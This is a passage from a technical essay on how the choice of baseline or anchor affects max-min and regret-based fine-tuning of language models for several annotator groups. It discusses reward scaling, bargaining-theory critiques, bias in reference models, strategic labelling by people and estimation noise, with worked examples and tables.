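Chidambaram and colleagues define regret slightly differently from the KL-penalised version in the tables. They train each group's own model with the KL penalty but leave the penalty out when they measure that model's reward. In the example with β = 1, group 1's own model produces C 98% of the time and obtains 6.91. Group 2 has weaker preferences, so its own model produces A only 56% of the time and obtains 3.50, well below its highest reward of 4. The difference between the two groups' anchors is 3.40, larger than under any method in the table,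 and the best share of C is 0.71. The KL penalty reduces the reward of group 2's model more than that of group 1's, which lowers group 2's anchor and makes its regret look smaller.

### Why an anchor does not fix the unit

Doubling group 1's rewards does not change which responses it prefers, but it doubles the reward difference between any two responses. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky shares stay at 1/12 and 2/15. The max-min share falls from 2/9 to 1/15 under the lowest-reward anchor, which hurts group 1, but rises from 2/3 to 4/5 under the highest-reward anchor, which helps it.

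The direction of the policy's shift depends on whether the tied groups are above or below their anchors. With the lowest reward as the anchor, both groups start 2.33 points above zero. Doubling group 1's reward puts it at 4.67, so group 2 counts as worst off and max-min shifts the policy towards it. With the highest reward as the anchor, both groups start 2 points below zero. Doubling increases group 1's shortfall to 4, so group 1 counts as worst off and the policy shifts towards it. The coin-toss share doesn't change, because both groups are at their anchors and doubling zero gives zero.

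Comparisons fix the size of a log-odds point but not how much a point matters to each group, so a developer who thought group 1's points should count double couldn't test this with comparisons alone.

Scaling each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 gives both groups the same unit by convention. The best share of C is then 6/13, or about 46%, and it doesn't change if group 1's rewards double. The lowest- and highest-reward anchors also give the same result after this scaling, because each group's highest reward is 1 above its lowest.

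The unit also affects the sum, which doesn't need an anchor. The raw totals for R, A, B and C are 3, 5, 6 and 8, so C wins. Over the four responses, the standard deviation of the rewards is 2.68 for group 1 and 1.09 for group 2. Dividing each group's rewards by its standard deviation gives totals of 4.04 for A, 3.87 for B and 3.53 for C, so A wins. This normalisation increases the weight of group 2's preferences relative to group 1's by a factor of about 2.5.

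Researchers who combine several objectives disagree about whether this reweighting is desirable. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains a model on a cluster-voting reward, which runs from 0 to 1, and a self-certainty reward on a different scale. Adding the two rewards before normalising lowered the model's accuracy, and the self-certainty reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten. Normalising each reward separately avoided this. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which trains a planning agent for mobile devices, rejects separate normalisation because dividing each reward by its own spread changes its effective weight and can change which attempt ranks highest.

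When the rewards belong to groups of people, developers have no independent measure of success for choosing between these approaches. In other settings, they can check which approach produces a more accurate model or a better agent.

### When anchors agree

Two anchors rank every policy the same way if the difference between them is the same for every group. The highest and lowest rewards are 7 points apart for group 1 and 3 points apart for group 2, so switching the anchor from one to the other changes c by 4. R is group 1's least favourite response but is 2 points above group 2's lowest reward, so measuring from R instead of the lowest reward lowers c by 2. In general, anchors based on extremes disagree with each other when the groups' reward ranges differ, and they disagree with an anchor based on the default when the groups differ in how good they think the default is.

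Anchors with different values of c can select the same policy. When the model must give one fixed response, anchoring at the lowest reward, the reference mean or the coin toss leads to B. From the reference mean, c would have to change by more than 2 to change the choice. Mixtures don't have this margin, because raising c by 0.9 moves the best share of C by ten percentage points as long as the model still mixes A and C.

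If one policy is at least as good as every alternative for every group, max-min selects it under any anchor. For example, if R and A were the only responses, max-min would select A regardless of c. The choice of anchor matters only when the groups' interests conflict, and it matters more when many policies on the line between the groups' favourites are available.

### Experimental comparisons

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on a fixed set of learned group rewards while varying only the anchor in the max-min objective. Developers could easily run this test by adding different constants to the same reward models and repeating the policy training. Existing comparisons vary other things, such as the method for combining objectives (Lu and Jiang).

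*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares taking the minimum, average or maximum of the groups' rewards with an adaptive rule, using six reward metrics. The adaptive rule often reached a fairness index of 0.99, where 1 means that every group gives a response the same reward, and it achieved higher alignment for the worst-off group than averaging did. Some of these metrics are distances, which have a natural zero. Learned group rewards don't, so the same index applied to them would depend on the anchor. For example, response B would be perfectly fair on raw rewards (3 for both groups) but unfair on gains measured from R (3 and 0).

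Researchers have compared max-min and minimax regret more directly for a single person whose preferences are uncertain. On synthetic data, *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) found that choosing questions by worst-case regret led to lower regret, while choosing them by worst-case utility led to higher worst-case utility. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), minimax-regret policies had much lower true regret than maximin policies. True regret is a natural measure when one unknown reward is correct, but with several groups, judging by regret would already favour one answer to who is worst off.

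In the closest experiment with groups, *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) trained one medical prediction model for patients who had taken different combinations of tests. A group with less informative tests has a higher prediction loss even under the best possible model, so they compared training for the group with the highest loss with training for the group with the highest excess loss. Excess loss, a form of regret, is a group's loss minus an estimate of the lowest loss it could achieve. A raw loss of zero means a perfect prediction, so neither version depends on an arbitrary constant.

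The table compares two versions of their model that differ only in this criterion. NHANES is a US health survey, Fed-Heart contains patients from four cardiology hospitals, and EMBED contains breast-imaging records. Lower numbers are better.

| Data | Highest group loss, trained on raw / excess loss | Highest excess loss, trained on raw / excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| NHANES | 0.547 / 0.541 | 0.275 / 0.264 |
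| Fed-Heart | 0.589 / 0.558 | 0.197 / 0.276 |
| EMBED | 1.049 / 1.057 | 0.177 / 0.165 |

The differences are small on NHANES and EMBED, and Konti and colleagues report no significance tests for them. On Fed-Heart, each version did better on the measure it was not trained to improve. Konti and colleagues attribute the poor result for excess loss to unreliable estimates for the smallest hospitals. They lower each estimate to allow for its uncertainty. For the Swiss hospital, which had only 123 patients, this reduced the anchor from 0.238 to 0.076, so the hospital appeared further from its best than the original estimate suggested.

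In another experiment, the NHANES features were divided between groups in a way that made the groups' lowest achievable losses differ more. With training on excess loss alone, the highest excess loss of any group was 0.295. Adding a method for sharing information between groups reduced this to 0.278, slightly better than the 0.284 achieved by the best version trained on raw loss.

The advantage was clearer on synthetic data, where Konti and colleagues could calculate each group's lowest possible loss almost exactly. Training on excess loss reduced the worst group's regret from 0.508 to 0.387 when groups shared some tests. When they shared none, it reduced regret from 0.270 to 0.124 with 100 patients in the rarest group, and from 0.460 to 0.195 with 30. When groups shared tests but were extremely unequal in size, regret barely changed, from 0.672 to 0.653. Konti and colleagues conclude that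 excess loss helps when it changes which group counts as worst off, which requires that the groups' lowest possible losses differ and can be estimated reliably.

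## Whether the baseline is fair, who can shift it, and how well it can be estimated

In the worked example, max-min gives group 1 a reward of 1 if developers measure rewards from the default response R, and 5 if they measure from each group's highest reward. To defend either result, developers need to know whether the baseline treats the groups fairly, whether a group could shift it by answering dishonestly, and whether they have enough comparisons to estimate it.

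### Bargaining baselines and justice

A status-quo baseline counts only changes from the default. Suppose ratings had shown that the levels in the example are real, so that R gives group 1 nothing and group 2 three points. Max-min on gains over R still picks A, which raises each group by one point and leaves group 1 three points behind. Repeating the procedure with A as the new default doesn't correct this. Any move towards C would leave group 2 worse off than A does, so the policy stays at A, and the first default permanently limits group 1 to a reward of 1.

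Philosophers and economists have long objected to bargaining theory as an account of justice for this reason. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in which Luke, a pianist, and his neighbour Matthew, a trumpeter, must divide up the evenings. Matthew would rather both played at once than neither, while Luke would prefer silence, so Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17. Rawls replies that dividing benefits by threat advantage is not a conception of justice, because it rewards the capacity to intimidate.

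Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* gives a starker case, in which workers may accept terrible wages because jobs are scarce and they would otherwise starve. A bargaining solution may predict this deal, but that does not make the deal good. Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), objects to the whole procedure of first setting what happens without agreement and then dividing the gains, because it carries inequalities of bargaining power into the result. John Roemer, in *The Mismarriage of Bargaining Theory and Distributive Justice* (1986), objects that bargaining theory uses only the utilities that people could reach and the utilities they get without agreement, so it has to treat a dispute over medicine and a dispute over luxuries alike if those numbers match.

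Rawls's point about intimidation applies least here, because annotators have nothing to threaten developers with. Sen's point applies to any group whose alternatives are poor. Roemer's point applies in full. Group 1 might get little from R because earlier training data neglected it or because its tastes are unusual, and we cannot tell which from its reward differences or its anchor.

David Gauthier, who defends bargaining as a basis for morality in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), answers by correcting the baseline. He excludes any advantage that people gained by making others worse off than they would have been in their absence. He argues that if a bargain starts from coercion, the victims have no reason to keep to it once the coercion ends. This correction would rule out a baseline that group 2 had obtained by making group 1 worse off. It might not help a group that developers merely overlooked,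 because even a poor assistant may leave that group better off than no assistant.

In the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998), Ken Binmore defends using the status quo as the baseline. He argues that a society can only reform from where it is, and that a reform that ignores existing power won't last, since no outside power enforces the society's agreements. He derives an egalitarian division of the gains when there is no outside enforcer, and a utilitarian one when there is. In fine-tuning, developers are outside enforcers because annotator groups have no veto. This weakens Binmore's case for the status quo, and his analysis points towards maximizing the sum of group rewards rather than the lowest one.

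The practical reason to use the reference model as the baseline is that its current users would otherwise keep it. This supports only a promise about losses from the update. To learn whom the reference model already serves badly, a developer needs evidence about that model itself.

### What reference models favour

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to US opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards liberal and well-educated respondents, and they represented some groups poorly, including people over 65.

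*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, suggests that the problem has persisted. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each, three of which had been chosen to express different values. The researchers used these choices to place each person on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression, and placed 21 language models on the same scales. People varied widely within every country, while the models' English answers clustered at the secular, self-expressive end. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly.

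Other measurements find smaller gaps. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), which I mark here as

 a check on the size of the problem, scores five models on how closely their answers match those of US survey respondents. The average score was 85.1 out of 100 for people aged 18 to 29 and 82.7 for those aged 65 or over. The gap was nearly seven points for OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, and 0.4 for Claude 3.5. Calibrating the models' answers raised both averages in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* but left the gap between them at 2.4 points.

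The fairness of a baseline also depends on its stage of training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares three base models, which have had no post-training, with their post-trained versions. The base models' answers were closer to the distribution of human answers in every setting. When asked to answer as members of different groups, the post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold. A base model may therefore be a fairer reference on questions of opinion, but few people would want one as an assistant. Preference fine-tuning usually starts somewhere between these two stages.

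Matching a group's opinions is also different from serving it well. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) examines the expertise of answers to prompts that mention a person's demographic group and occupation. Instruction tuning generally raised the level of expertise but left the groups' ranking largely unchanged. It also widened the gaps in the answers' reading level between age groups and between education groups. Simpler answers may suit some readers, so these wider gaps aren't clearly harmful.

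Earlier annotators can also influence the reference, so a status-quo baseline can preserve their preferences. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), models fine-tuned on women's feedback produced less toxic text than models fine-tuned on men's, across seven architectures.

None of these studies measures group values under a reference policy on a common scale, which would be necessary to settle the fairness dispute. Tasks with checkable outcomes would come closest to such a measurement. For instance, developers could test how often members of each group complete a form correctly with the model's help.

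### How the KL penalty passes on the reference model's bias

The reference model influences the result even if developers choose a different anchor. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a single reward that represents people's preferences exactly. Under the known solution to the KL-penalised problem, training multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing y₁ rather than y₂ by exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β).

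Suppose β = 1 and people prefer y₁ 60% of the time, so the exponential of the reward difference is 1.5. If the reference policy produces y₁ 10% of the time, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:6, and the trained model produces y₁ about 14% of the time. If the reference policy never produces y₁, the trained model won't either, whatever the reward. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse.

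They propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output, so that the model produces responses in proportion to people's preferences. With Llama-2-7B, this reduced a measure of mismatch with the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57, although the responses became more than twice as long. As evidence that collapse occurs in practice, they compared the probabilities of two sampled responses and found that the reference model usually gave nearly all the weight to one. As they note, longer texts have much lower probabilities, so this imbalance may reflect length more than preference.

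The same mechanism limits what max-min can do. Suppose group 1 gives response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0, while group 2 does the reverse. These rewards are already comparable, so they need no anchor. The reference policy produces A 90% of the time. With β = 1, max-min puts all its weight on group 2, yet the trained policy still produces A 77% of the time. An even split requires β to be at most 1/ln 9, or about 0.46. With the reference as the anchor, the policy doesn't move, as in the earlier case of opposed interests.

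### Strategic answers

The discussion so far assumes that the groups answer honestly. In the worked example, group 1 can change the outcome by changing how consistently its members choose their favourite. When the favourite's true lead is one point, choosing it 62% of the time makes the lead look like half a point, and choosing it 88% of the time makes the lead look like two points.

The table shows the share of response C, group 1's favourite, when group 1's answers halve or double all of that group's reward differences. Group 2 answers honestly, and there is no KL penalty.

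| Anchor | Honest | Halved | Doubled | Upper limit from rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response R | 0 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Lowest reward | 2/9 | 5/12 | 1/15 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Highest reward | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1 |

If the anchor is R or the lowest reward, group 1 benefits from understating its gains, because it then appears to have benefited little. If the anchor is the highest reward, it benefits from exaggerating them, because its shortfall then looks larger. Exaggerating only the reward of C, from 7 to 14, is enough to increase C's share to 13/16.

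The reference response protects honest groups from other groups' lies better than the highest-reward anchor does. Since R is an available policy, no group's reported gain over it can end up negative, and an honest group's reported gain is its true gain. Other groups' lies can therefore reduce an honest group's share of the improvement but can't push it below R, apart from estimation errors. The highest-reward anchor has no such floor, and if another group exaggerates its preference for C enough, group 2 can end up close to its worst reward.

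Rescaling the rewards does not change the coin toss in this example because no policy improves on it for both groups. If a good compromise existed, each group could again understate how much it gains from that compromise.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study such incentives formally in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a method strategyproof if no labeller can improve their expected result by answering according to a false reward function. Their counterexample for MaxMin-RLHF has two labellers with linear rewards and two responses, a and b. The first labeller's rewards are ½ for a and ¾ for b, and the second's are ½ and ⅜. Max-min picks a. The first labeller then answers as if they disliked a feature that only a has, which lowers their apparent reward for a to 0. Max-min switches to b, which raises the first labeller's actual reward from ½ to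 ¾.

The lie works because this version compares raw linear rewards. It would fail if rewards were measured as gains over a, because b still makes the second labeller worse off than a does. If the reference were b instead, the first labeller would get b without lying, so labellers have a reason to dispute the choice of reference.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with an average reward only 1/k as high as the best policy's. They rely on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem about voting and its extension to lotteries. The extension implies that a strategyproof rule must be a mixture of rules that each either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. In the hard case, each labeller has a different favourite worth 1, all share a second choice worth almost 1, and everything else is worth almost nothing to them.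 Following a randomly chosen labeller's wishes then gives each labeller an expected reward of about 1/k, although the shared second choice would give everyone nearly 1.

The theorem is about the average reward, but the same case also limits max-min. The lowest reward can't exceed the average, so a strategyproof method may leave the worst-off person with about 1/k even when some policy would give everyone almost 1.

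These results assume that rewards are linear in known features and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The counterexample also assumes unlimited data and no KL penalty. Labellers can answer as if they held any reward function within a size limit, but they must know enough about the others to benefit. A paid annotator who never uses the model has little reason to answer falsely. One member of a large group has little influence on the group's reward, so members would need to coordinate. The sorting step in MaxMin-RLHF could make manipulation easier. A few people who answer alike and unlike everyone else might be given their own group, and max-min ignores group size.

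As a remedy, Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the labellers' estimated weights on each feature and choose a policy that does well under cautious estimates of those medians. A labeller can't move a median far by exaggerating. If policies can vary each feature independently, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. The method approaches the highest average reward as the number of labellers and the amount of data both grow.

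This protection is hard to combine with concern for the worst off. If three labellers want more of a feature and two want less, the median reflects what the three want, however badly the result serves the other two. An experiment in which real groups had a stake in the deployed model could show how much manipulation to expect, and whether preventing it justifies giving less weight to the worst off.

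### Noise and the lowest value

Honest answers still give noisy estimates. Suppose V̂_u is an unbiased estimate of each group's anchored value V_u. Then

E[min over u of V̂_u] ≤ min over u of V_u,

because the lowest estimate tends to belong to a group whose error happens to be negative. If all groups are equally well off and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation s, the lowest estimate is on average 0.56s too low with two groups, 1.16s too low with five and 1.54s too low with ten.

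Small groups supply fewer comparisons, so their estimates vary more and are more often the lowest. Suppose ten groups are equally well off, and the standard error is 0.5 for one small group and 0.1 for each of the other nine. The small group then has the lowest estimate 38% of the time, compared with about 7% for each of the others. Even if it is 0.3 points better off than the rest, it has the lowest estimate 19% of the time, about twice as often as any other group. Noise can also hide real disadvantage. If the small group is 0.3 points worse off than the rest, another group still has the lowest estimate 38% of the time.

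Some of this noise averages out during training because the algorithm samples new prompts and responses at every iteration, but errors in a group's reward model persist because that model stays fixed. A small group can therefore appear worst-off throughout training because of a chance error in its reward model. Developers could refit the reward models on resampled annotators and report, alongside the group values, how often the worst-off group changes.

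A small group's reward model may also say more about its starting point than about the group.

MaxMin-RLHF starts each group's reward model from a pretrained one, and a few comparisons may not move it far from that starting point. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to adopt a group's perspective was not enough to fix this.

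### Noise in the anchor

An anchor adds its own error. The average reward over many reference responses is fairly stable, because independent errors in individual scores partly cancel. The highest reward is much less reliable, because the reward model often overrates the top-scoring response.

Suppose a group likes 100 responses equally and the reward model scores each with an independent normal error. The highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 for a large group and 1 for a small group, anchoring at the highest score puts the large group's anchor 0.5 points too high and the small group's 2.5 points too high. Noise alone then makes the small group's regret look two points larger than the large group's. Anchoring at the lowest score instead puts the small group's anchor 2.5 points too low, which makes the group look better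 off and less in need of help.

Developers can reduce the first error by splitting the data in half. They use a reward model fitted to one half to pick each group's best response, and a model fitted to the other half to estimate that response's reward. The estimate may be somewhat too low, because the selected response may not be the best, but chance no longer inflates it.

### What the comparisons must cover

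Zhong and colleagues measure the reliability of such estimates with a coverage coefficient. With linear rewards, a group's value is θ_u · z, where z is the average feature vector of the policy's responses. Let Σ_u be the average of XXᵀ over the group's comparisons, where X is the difference between the two responses' features. The error in the estimated value satisfies

|θ̂_u · z − θ_u · z| ≤ ‖θ̂_u − θ_u‖_Σ × ‖Σ_u^(−1/2) z‖,

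where ‖v‖_Σ is the square root of vᵀΣ_u v. The first factor shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The second is the coverage coefficient, which is large when z points in a direction in which the compared responses rarely differed.

The 2024 version by Zhong and colleagues subtracts each group's lowest reward, so it also needs data on each group's worst responses. Their bound for the sum of group rewards, which needs no zero point, involves only the best policy. They note that multi-party training can therefore need more data than the single-reward case studied in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023).

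Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's bound also lets developers subtract a fixed vector v from z, chosen to make the coefficient small. Like the bias vector ν discussed earlier, v is harmless with one reward, but with several groups, choosing v for statistical convenience also sets the groups' zero points.

Subtracting a baseline can reduce the amount of data needed as well as increase it. Suppose there are two features, and the average squared difference between compared responses is 0.01 in the first and 1 in the second. The differences are uncorrelated, and the new policy's average features are (1, 1).

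| Quantity estimated | Feature vector | Coverage coefficient | Relative number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value | (1, 1) | 10.05 | 101 |
| Gain over a reference with features (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Shortfall from a best response with features (1.3, 5) | (0.3, 4) | 5 | 25 |

The last column gives the number of comparisons needed for the same error bound, as a multiple of the number needed for the gain over the reference. The new policy and the reference have the same first feature, so that feature's poorly estimated weight cancels in the gain. The best response lies far from anything annotators compared, so its reward is largely an extrapolation. The raw value needs the most data because it depends on the weight of a feature that hardly varied.

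The 2026 revision by Zhong and colleagues uses a shared constant C_0 and compares raw values, so the data must determine each group's reward level from the features. If every response had the same first feature, comparisons could not determine that feature's weight and the coefficient for the raw value would be infinite, but the gain over the reference would be as easy to estimate as before.

Zhong and colleagues guard against errors by giving each policy the lowest value consistent with the data. In max-min training, this caution favours groups with few comparisons, because their range of plausible values is widest. If developers apply it to gains over the reference policy, a very small group can keep the model from moving away from that policy, because the reference policy has a gain of exactly zero for everyone, while every other policy might harm a group about which little is known.

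Sampling more responses in the standard way won't necessarily fill the gaps. Zhang and colleagues found that when models sampled four responses to an everyday prompt this way, only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. A group that wants such responses seldom sees its favourite, so its highest observed reward is too low and its regret looks small even if the model serves it badly. This error works against the group, unlike the upward bias from picking the highest of many noisy scores.

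Asking a single model for four responses representing diverse values raised the shares to 60% and 53%. Training on choices among such responses steered models towards each kind of value more successfully than training on standard samples from 21 models. This variety helps with a regret anchor because it brings each group's favourite response into the data. With a reference anchor, developers can also measure the gain directly by having annotators compare new responses with the reference.
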